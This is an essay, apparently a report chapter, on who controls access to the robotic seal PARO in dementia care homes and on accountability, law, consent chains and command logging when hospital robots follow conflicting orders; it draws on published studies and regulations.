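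In a technical review, *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026) write that older adults are usually the intended beneficiaries of robotic systems but "not always the primary interface users". Staff often handle the alerts and the data, for example. PARO hardly has an interface, and the resident uses it directly. But she depends on staff to charge it, clean it and bring it to her, so making the robot easier to use would not give her much more control. A permission table would miss this dependence, because she needs no permission to stroke the robot once it is on her lap.

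### One day with PARO

Suppose a home for people with dementia owns one PARO. It spends the morning on its charger in a locked office.

A care worker may decide who joins a session with a social robot, leaving out residents who are ill or who disliked the robot before. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026) describes similar choices in six Japanese group homes. Staff excluded residents who showed an aversion to PARO, a robotic seal, and checked each day that the others were well and willing to take part.

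At one o'clock, the care worker puts PARO, a robotic seal, on the table in the day room and announces that it is here. A woman in a wheelchair cannot lift it, so the care worker puts it on her lap, guides her hand to its fur and tells her that the seal likes her. Ten minutes later, it is somebody else's turn, but the woman keeps hold of a flipper. The care worker has to judge whether she wants more time or hasn't noticed that her turn is over.

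At two in the afternoon, a care worker says it is time to put away PARO, a robotic seal, then disinfects it and locks it in the office. At seven, a resident asks for "the baby", her name for PARO. The care worker on the evening shift doesn't know what she means and has no key to the office. Nobody has decided to refuse her, and the home has no record that she asked.

### Why staff keep a robot or give it up

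Staff may like what a robot does for residents and still decide against using it. Ohno, Zeid and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term care residents and staff perspectives on PARO using video-reflexive ethnography (VRE)*, brought PARO to a 36-bed dementia unit in British Columbia twice a week for four weeks. Ten residents took part, each for 5 to 10 minutes per session. Seven regularly touched the robot or talked to it, and three preferred to watch. One woman turned down teatime, which she used to love, to stay with PARO.

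Ten staff then watched video clips of the sessions. They were pleased by the residents' reactions, but the unit's manager concluded that "a high functional robot is not really needed". PARO costs about $6,000, while the unit's comfort toys, including dolls and robotic cats, cost a couple of hundred. Frail residents in wheelchairs struggled to hold PARO. The manager had hoped for something that would free up staff time, but staff would have to disinfect the robot, sanitise residents' hands, and watch in case somebody tried to feed it, as residents had done with another robotic animal.

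Most of these reasons are sensible, but the manager also thought residents liked the unit's soft toys just as much as PARO. The sessions offered only PARO, so residents could not choose between them. Ohno and colleagues acknowledge that most of their findings came from certain participants, including the manager, and that hierarchy may have discouraged others from voicing concerns.

Staff beliefs about good care can matter as much as workload in whether a home uses a robot. The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months in a Japanese care home that tried PARO, the humanoid robot Pepper and the lifting robot Hug, but adopted none of them. In *Relatives and Robots*, a published conversation with Danely, Wright describes staff having to clean, store, update and move the machines. Over 80% of the care workers reported back pain, yet they rejected the Hug, partly because they wanted to care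 with their own hands and thought it disrespectful to move residents by machine. The home later adopted robotic vacuum cleaners, which did a job the staff disliked.

Staff may also underestimate what residents get out of a robot. Hundt (2024) reviews Wright's book about that home in *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?* and argues that the book's portrayal of residents suggests PARO may have worked better than the care team or Wright indicated.

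Giving residents more time with a robot does not always mean more work for staff. In Inoue and colleagues' trial, 85 residents completed a month of hour-long PARO sessions, held either once or three times a week. Staff's ratings of how burdensome they found residents' symptoms improved by 3.3 points more with three weekly sessions than with one, although the symptoms themselves did not differ significantly between the groups.

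This is weak evidence that PARO reduces the burden on staff. The trial had no group without PARO, the pandemic ended it early, and the homes with one weekly session started with higher burden scores. The staff who gave the ratings also knew how often the robot came. PARO's developer co-wrote the paper, although he did not collect or analyse the data. Still, the routine required little work from staff, who mainly brought the robot, took it away and stepped in if somebody monopolised it.

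### What residents lose without PARO

Whether staff control matters depends partly on how much good the robot does. *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest test, an Australian trial in 2014 and 2015 with 415 residents with dementia in 28 care homes. Nine homes got the robotic seal PARO, ten got a PARO with its robotic features switched off, and nine continued with usual care.

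A research assistant gave each resident the seal for 15 minutes, three afternoons a week for ten weeks. The assistant read a short scripted introduction, then left the resident to do as they liked with the seal. In earlier studies, somebody had encouraged the residents, which made it hard to tell whether the robot or the human company had helped.

The table shows the results after ten weeks, with the size of each significant difference in standard deviations.

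| Outcome | PARO against the switched-off seal | PARO against usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | Better by 0.61 | Not applicable |
| Talking to or about the seal | Better by 0.29 | Not applicable |
| Pleasure, on video | No significant difference | Better by 0.20 |
| Agitation, on video | No significant difference | Better by 0.12 |
| Agitation, rated by staff | No significant difference | No significant difference |

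So a resident who gets a soft toy instead of PARO probably loses little on average. PARO's advantage over usual care in pleasure also shrank as the novelty wore off, from 0.78 standard deviations in the first week to 0.35 in the tenth. In an American study reported in *The benefits of and barriers to using a social robot PARO*, however, activity levels rose over seven weeks. Individuals can also differ from the average, and the woman who gave up her tea might have missed the robot a good deal.

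Anger increased slightly in the PARO group compared with usual care in the first and fifth weeks. Moyle and colleagues reviewed the videos and found that the increase came from a small group of residents, who were not angry at the robot. Some were angry because it had interrupted them, because other residents kept handling it, or because somebody took it away. In those cases, the harm came largely from how people managed access to PARO.

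### Protection, and what it costs residents

Staff have good reasons to control access. A resident may find PARO frightening, and a very agitated resident could throw it at another. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* reports one study's advice to restrict PARO to residents with low or moderate agitation. Those residents, and people with milder cognitive impairment, had benefited more from it.

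As a general rule, though, this would exclude people who might enjoy a robot. In a trial of cheaper robot pets, *Implementing affordable socially assistive pet robots in care homes* (2022), interactions were more common among residents with moderate or severe dementia and among those who felt lonely. The two studies used different robots and measured different things, so neither establishes who should have one. It would be better to offer the robot to an agitated resident at a calm moment, with someone nearby, than to rule her out because of her diagnosis.

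Deception is harder to deal with. Some residents may believe that the seal is alive, and a care worker who says "He likes you" encourages that belief. Staff could instead describe what the robot does ("It moved when you stroked it") and answer honestly if a resident asks whether it is real. If she still believes the seal is alive and is happy, taking it away seems worse than letting her keep it. Staff should step in, though, if she becomes upset because she thinks it is starving.

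Shoesmith et al. (2024) describe a related objection, that using such robots may treat dementia as a second childhood. Being treated like a child can be dispiriting. But one of the recreation staff in the Canadian unit thought PARO gave residents a chance to look after somebody, when usually others looked after them. A care worker may find the seal childish when the resident does not. A daughter may know that her mother would once have hated it, and staff should take that seriously, but the mother's current reaction is probably better evidence of what she wants now.

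Sharing a $6,000 robot also means rationing it. Inoue and colleagues provided one PARO for every four or five participants, and without staff the most assertive resident might have kept it for the whole hour. Equal turns are not always fair, though, because some people only want to watch. A few robotic cats that residents could keep in their own rooms would reduce the rationing and the cleaning between users. Staff have good reason to put a shared furry robot away during an outbreak of stomach flu, but they need to remember to bring it back.

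The main argument against staff control is that residents can use the robot only when it suits the staff's schedule. The Japanese sessions always fell between noon and three, and in Canada even the staff could not get PARO outside the scheduled sessions. Fixed hours make sense in a study, but in an ordinary home they would leave a resident who is lonely at eight in the evening without the robot.

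Busse, Kernebeck and colleagues (2021), in *Views on Using Social Robots in Professional Caregiving*, analysed a workshop held in Zurich in February 2020 with 88 participants, including health professionals, students, patient advocates and software developers. When they discussed care entirely by robots, participants said people should be able to refuse care at any time. They feared that a robot might offer standardised care that patients could not control or did not want. Staff could cause the same problem by scheduling a fixed hour with PARO for everyone.

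The workshop participants also pointed out that health professionals may treat people differently because they like some more than others, whereas robots might treat everyone equally. This advantage disappears if staff choose who gets the robot. Even a fair-minded care worker may offer PARO more often to a resident who smiles and thanks her.

However, staff cannot always leave a resident alone with the robot. A frail resident may need somebody to hold it steady, and that person cannot help other residents at the same time, for example by taking them to the toilet. The Canadian staff thought PARO would need constant supervision. The Australian trial suggests that many residents can manage 15 minutes without encouragement, although an assistant was filming during some of the sessions. Homes could therefore decide how much supervision each resident needs instead of supervising everyone constantly.

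### Giving residents more of a say

A home could start by recording each resident's specific preferences in the care plan. An entry might read, "Likes PARO on her lap after supper. Calls it the baby. Gets upset if someone takes it suddenly." With that note, the evening care worker would have understood the woman's request. Another resident's entry might say that he likes to watch but not to touch, like one man in the Canadian unit who said seeing others with PARO made him happy.

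Staff should date these entries and recheck them, because a dislike may not last. In *Robotic Seals as Therapeutic Tools in an Aged Care Facility*, an Australian study, recreational therapists went back to residents who had been wary of the seals, and some of these residents then stroked one. Other residents had dismissed the seal straight away. Staff can reasonably offer the seal again on another day, but they should not keep offering it every week to a resident who has refused twice. If she later reaches for it, staff can update the entry.

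Residents also need a way to ask for the robot. The Canadian manager suggested keeping PARO in a visible basket in the corner, where residents who can walk over could point to it or pick it up. Residents who cannot walk or speak could use a picture card. Staff need not hand over the robot at once, since another resident may have it, but they should tell the resident when it will be available.

Declining to use a robot should be easier than asking for one, and a resident should not have to give a reason. A resident may also object to being near the robot. If PARO, a robotic seal, is making noise in the day room and a resident in a wheelchair cannot leave without help, staff should offer to move either her or the robot.

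When staff turn down a request, they could note in one line the time, the reason and when they will offer the robot again. Routine turn-taking would not need a note. If "nobody free" appears every evening, the manager can change the timetable or buy a few robotic cats. If staff keep refusing the same resident for different reasons, somebody should ask why. The notes would not cover residents who never ask, so the home should also check now and then who has not had the robot for a month.

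### Reading assent without words

Assent is a person's own agreement, in words or behaviour, when somebody else may have given formal consent. In all three PARO studies, relatives gave consent for at least some residents, and the researchers or staff also sought the residents' assent. Ohno and colleagues asked again each time PARO moved to another person, and took it away at any sign of discomfort.

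Many people with dementia can say what they think. For *IT'S MY BUDDY*, Hung and Chaudhury (2019) interviewed ten older hospital patients with dementia about PARO, and one theme in their answers was that the robot was like a buddy.

If a resident cannot speak, staff can put the robot where she can see it and wait. If she looks at it, leans forward or reaches out, they can bring it closer. If she turns her head away, stiffens or pushes it off, they should remove it. Sitting still with a robot on her lap is not clear agreement, because she may be unable to lift it off.

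Guiding a resident's hand to the robot seal may help if she is too weak to reach, but it can also make her appear to stroke a robot she never chose to touch. The care worker should let go after a moment and see whether the hand stays or moves by itself. If the worker is unsure, she can slide the seal a few centimetres away and watch whether the resident follows it with her eyes or hand. A colleague who knows the resident well may recognise a sign that others miss, and staff can add it to the care plan.

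Staff should check again before taking the robot away. A warning a few minutes earlier, or a soft toy to hold instead, might prevent some of the anger that Moyle and colleagues saw. If the woman still holds on and nobody else is waiting, the care worker can leave PARO with her and come back later.

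## Who answers for harm when a robot follows an order?

When a robot hurts somebody while following an order, responsibility may fall on the person who gave the order, anyone who might have been able to stop the robot, the hospital that decided whose orders it follows, and the manufacturer. As of December 2026, European and American rules mostly deal with whether a person can intervene, and contain very little about whose command should count.

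### Tracing one fall

Suppose the woman with the new hip agrees at nine in the morning to a walk that her physician has ordered. By three she is dizzy, and the nurse tells the robot to wait. The physician, in her office, sees that the task is on hold and repeats the order. The hospital has set the robot to follow physicians over nurses, so it helps the patient up and starts the walk. The patient faints ten metres down the corridor, falls and breaks the hip again.

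The physician's responsibility depends mostly on what she saw before she repeated the order. If her screen showed "Nurse has stopped this walk: patient dizzy", she went ahead despite a warning. If it showed "Task on hold. Resume?", she may have thought the robot was waiting for a lift.

The nurse was right to tell the robot to wait. If he then stood by the bed and watched it raise the patient, he will have to explain why he didn't press the emergency stop. But he may have gone to another patient, believing the robot would wait, which was reasonable unless the hospital had told him otherwise. A nurse can normally refuse to carry out an unsafe order, but here the robot carried it out without him.

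The hospital let a physician release a nurse's hold just by repeating the order. Whoever approved that setting may have done so months earlier and never met the patient. In this version of events, the hospital probably bears the most responsibility, because physicians and nurses were bound to disagree about a walk.

The manufacturer would find it hard to defend itself if the ranking was the factory setting, or if the robot had a low blood pressure reading and did not act on it. If the hospital had switched off a safer setting, the manufacturer could cite that in its defence.

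Blaming one of the four does not clear the others. The physician may have been careless and the setting bad, so a hospital that disciplines her should still change the setting.

### What intensive care nurses expect to answer for

*Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement, Professional Accountability* (Sengul, Yilmaz Akyaz and colleagues, 2026) reports on seven online focus groups with 38 intensive care nurses from two Istanbul hospitals, held between April and June 2026. The nurses discussed five invented scenarios, including a robot helping patients to move, a disagreement within the team, and a persuasive but wrong AI recommendation.

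They treated authority and accountability as inseparable. One argued that AI should not make decisions because it would not be responsible for a wrong one. Another said that "we cannot blame AI" and that nurses would be at fault if they followed a recommendation without questioning it and the patient came to harm.

The nurses rejected robot autonomy in giving medicines, touching patients, entering a patient's room without a nurse, and caring for critically ill children. They would accept help with transport, paperwork, dose calculations and heavy work, as long as they stayed in control. One wanted nurses to do everything that involved physical contact, but another would share hands-on care with a robot that asked her first.

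The participants were describing what they expected rather than what they had experienced. Thirty-five of the 38 had never or rarely used AI for problems in intensive care, their average age was about 28, and most worked at one private university hospital. The study includes no case in which somebody blamed a nurse for what a robot did.

The nurses' view that whoever makes a decision should answer for it is persuasive as a principle, but much less reliable as a description of what happens after an accident. The nurse in the corridor is the easiest person to identify, because his name is on the rota and he was nearest to the patient, even if the robot would not obey him. The person who chose the robot's permission settings had far more control over whether the patient fell, but may not appear in the patient's notes. Prosecutors in the Vaught case charged the nurse, although the hospital's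 use of overrides was in dispute.

The nurses' readiness to accept blame could also make things worse for them. A hospital could add a "confirm" button, have nurses press it 40 times a shift, and then treat every robot movement as a nurse's decision. Sengul and colleagues warn against making nurses merely the final approvers of what a machine proposes. It is fair to hold a nurse responsible for a robot's movement only if the nurse knew about it in time and had a control that would have stopped it.

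### What the law covers

| Rules | Start date | Who may command | Whether someone can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as employment; 2 August 2028 for AI in products | No role named | Yes, in detail |
| EU machinery regulation | 20 January 2027 | Limits on what a remote supervisor may order | Yes |
| EU medical device regulation | May 2021 | Manufacturer describes the intended users | Indirectly, through general safety requirements |
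| EU product liability directive | Products sold after 9 December 2026 | Nothing | Nothing direct; it covers compensation |
| US federal device rules | In force | A licensed practitioner must direct the use of some devices | Indirectly, through general safety requirements |
| US state negligence law | In force | Partly, through professional duties | Partly, through the duty to escalate |

The AI Act, as published online by the European Commission, comes closest to addressing the nurses' concern. *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it "in a safe state". *Article 26* requires hospitals and other users of these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital would be unlikely to comply if it named the nurse as overseer but gave him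 no working way to stop the robot.

But it could name the physician instead. Neither article mentions roles, so a robot that ignored the nurse might still comply with both. An explanatory passage in the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for systems that are "responsive to the human operator", but this doesn't settle which operator a robot should follow when two disagree.

These duties also do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to the dates in the table. A manufacturer that has sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital could therefore buy a newly made robot in 2029 that meets none of these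 requirements.

The same regulation took machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. It must carry over the design rule on human oversight but is not required to carry over Article 26. The manufacturer of a robot that counts as machinery will therefore have to make oversight possible, but the hospital may have no duty under these rules to give the overseer any authority. Employment and health law may fill some of the gap.

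A robot's legal category depends largely on the purpose its manufacturer declares. A robot sold for rehabilitation is probably a medical device, while one sold to fetch things and steady people may be machinery. Medical devices remain under the AI Act's main regime for now, although the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would change the Act's list of product laws as part of simplifying the device rules. The AI in a robot may also fall outside the high-risk category. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, AI that only assists users or optimises performance is not automatically a safety component if its failure creates no danger. Software that plans towel deliveries would be an example.

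The European Union's machinery regulation is the only one of these European laws with much detail about commands. It allows the remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine only to stop it, start it, or move it to a safe position. The supervisor must also be able to see the machine and its working area, directly or by camera. If the physician in her office counted as the supervisor, she could not lawfully have a control that started the walk unless she could see the corridor. Read literally, the same condition covers remote stopping, which is another reason to have a stop button on the robot itself. The regulation requires manufacturers to prevent unauthorised use of the controls where necessary, but does not define who is authorised. The older 2006 directive applies to machines that reach the market before 20 January 2027, according to Baker McKenzie (2025).

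The product liability directive applies after the harm and makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, without the injured person having to prove negligence. The patient would still have to show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her fall, though courts can presume some of this if the manufacturer withholds evidence or the technology is too complex for her to prove it. It would be fairly clear that the robot was defective if its stop button failed, but not if it correctly applied the hospital's bad setting. As Haklidir argues in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the idea of a defect does not fit harm that builds up through several small steps without any single malfunction.

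The United States has no general equivalent of the AI Act. Federal device rules allow some devices to be used only under a practitioner licensed to direct their use. This covers who may order the treatment but not who may start today's walk. If a medical device may have caused a death, the hospital or nursing home must report it to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. For a serious injury, it must notify the manufacturer. State courts usually decide who pays, based on whether each person took reasonable care. Courts that follow the Darling case would consider whether the nurse phoned anybody after the physician overruled him.

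### How many designs include a person in control

Ragusa and colleagues looked for governance mechanisms, such as human oversight, override and auditable records, in the 93 remote care systems they reviewed. They did not count data protection alone. For 24 systems, they found no mechanism or could not tell from the paper whether there was one.

| What the system does | No mechanism found, or too little information |
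|---|---|
| Analyses, alerts or recommends, and leaves the action to people | 20 of 67 |
| Prepares or triggers an action that a person must authorise or supervise | 1 of 14 |
| Acts without immediate confirmation | 2 of 8 |

The systems that need authorisation do best, perhaps because any description of such a system has to mention who authorises it. The last row is more worrying, but eight systems are too few for a firm conclusion. Ragusa and colleagues also point out that a prototype may have safeguards that its designers did not describe.

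The count probably makes the field look better prepared than it is, because a paper could pass by mentioning human supervision in general. Ragusa and colleagues ask who can stop a robot, reverse an automated action or review it afterwards, but they do not report how many papers answer those questions. Probably well under 69 papers name a role for all three.

### Consent that passes through several machines

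When robots pass a task from one to another, the final action can also differ from what the patient agreed to. Haklidir calls this consent chain degradation. In his example, a patient agrees to let a robot nurse help with "daily care". The robot nurse assigns a pharmacy robot to deliver a medicine, and the pharmacy robot assigns a bedside robot to administer it. Hours later, the bedside robot gives the drug to the patient, who may have thought "daily care" meant help with washing.

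Haklidir gives four reasons why a patient's consent weakens as it passes from one machine to the next. The patient may change her mind as time passes. Later machines do not receive the conditions she attached. Her words were vague, and each machine interprets them a little more broadly. Many physical actions also cannot be undone, so a misunderstanding does more damage than it would between two computer programs.

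His proposed software starts by storing what the patient agreed to: which actions, where, for how long, with what exceptions, and whether one machine may pass the task to another. The default is that it may not. At each handover, the software records both machines, the time, the circumstances and the part of the consent that moved on. It also measures how far the permissions have spread:

scope creep = 1 − (permissions the patient agreed to ÷ all permissions the last machine has)

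If the last machine has four permissions and the patient agreed to three of them, the result is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25.

A second formula decides when to ask the patient again. Each item runs from 0 to 1, and the weights are Haklidir's illustration for a hospital:

risk = 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × delay + 0.2 × length of chain + 0.2 × vagueness

For the medicine, he sets irreversibility at 0.6. Three of the permitted eight hours have passed, which gives 0.375, and the chain has three of the permitted five machines, which gives 0.6. He sets vagueness at 0.3. The weighted sum is 0.24 + 0.075 + 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.495, which is above his threshold of 0.45, so the robot asks. Moving a pillow scores 0.215, so the robot goes ahead.

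The margin is small, because if the robots had given the same medicine without delay, the risk would have been 0.42 and the formula alone would have let them proceed. A separate check should still detect that the patient never mentioned medicines. The 0.6 also looks low, since Haklidir himself writes that nobody can recover a medicine once a patient has taken it.

Under the proposal's firmest rule, the robot must ask a person directly for any action rated 0.7 or higher on irreversibility, regardless of the score. Haklidir includes physical contact with a vulnerable person in this group. The patient's agreement at nine covered a walk while she felt well. Under this rule, the walking robot would have asked her again at three o'clock, and she could have told it that she was dizzy.

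Nobody has built or tested the software. It does not yet handle a patient who withdraws consent partway through a task, and it cannot detect that somebody agreed under pressure. Patients may also start saying yes automatically if robots ask them too often, as staff do when they see too many warnings. A hospital could avoid most of the problem for now by forbidding robots to delegate any task that involves touching a patient or giving a medicine.

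### What to record about a command

Most of the questions about the fall are questions of fact, and a good record would answer them within minutes. The entries might look like this:

| Time | Person and role | What happened | Information the robot had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:04 | Dr A, physician (badge) | Ordered a 30-metre walk; patient agreed | Blood pressure 128/76 at 08:50 |
| 15:02 | Nurse B, caring for the patient (badge) | Objected: "Wait, she's dizzy" | Blood pressure 94/58 at 14:40 |
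| 15:05 | Dr A, physician (office login) | Repeated the order; her screen showed the hold but not the reason | No new reading |
| 15:06 | None | Robot started the walk | Setting: a physician can release a nurse's hold. Approved 3 March by the robot committee |
| 15:08 | Nurse B | Pressed stop after the fall | Patient on the floor |

A log that contained only commands would show two orders from a physician and a late stop by a nurse. The full log also shows that the physician never saw the reason for the hold, that the robot had a low reading, and that a committee had approved the setting that decided the matter. The record should also include anything the robot refused to do and how it identified each person, because a badge may be borrowed.

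The same information would help a hospital show that its oversight is real. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that "an organizational chart is not an oversight control" and recommends evidence such as a named reviewer, the trigger for stepping in and the route for escalation.

A record can also mislead. If the nurse said "wait" and the robot did not recognise the word, the second row would be missing, and he would appear to have said nothing. Staff should be able to add a signed note afterwards, without changing the original entries. The robot could also keep the last 30 seconds of sound in memory, overwriting it continuously and saving it only when somebody presses stop or a patient falls.

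### When the record becomes surveillance

Even 30 seconds of sound may include a patient crying or a nurse complaining about a colleague. A log of every command also shows, over time, who works slowly, who objects to physicians and which patient refuses to wash. Such a log could discourage nurses from stopping the robot, which is what the hospital most needs them to do. If managers compared nurses by how often they stopped it, some would hesitate before pressing the button, just as logging deterred some Norwegian hospital staff from opening records.

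There is a strong case for detailed records when a robot moves a patient, carries a medicine or overrides an objection. When it delivers towels, the time and destination are enough. Continuous video would settle more disputes than a written log, but very few disputes justify filming people being washed and undressed.

Hospitals should use the detailed log entries only to review harm, near misses and overrides, not for routine performance ratings. European law gives some support for this limit. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. AI that used the log to rate nurses would count as high-risk under the Act's employment category, with duties applying from December 2027.

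It is harder to decide how long to keep the entries. Article 26 sets a minimum of six months for automatic logs, but under the product liability directive an injured person generally has three years to sue. A hospital could delete routine entries after six months and keep those connected with an injury or complaint until any claim is over. It would have to apply this rule evenly, because if it kept only the entries about nurses' mistakes, it would lose the evidence about its own settings.

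Patients and staff should be able to read the entries about themselves. The patient could then learn that the nurse had tried to stop the walk, which the hospital might be reluctant to tell her.
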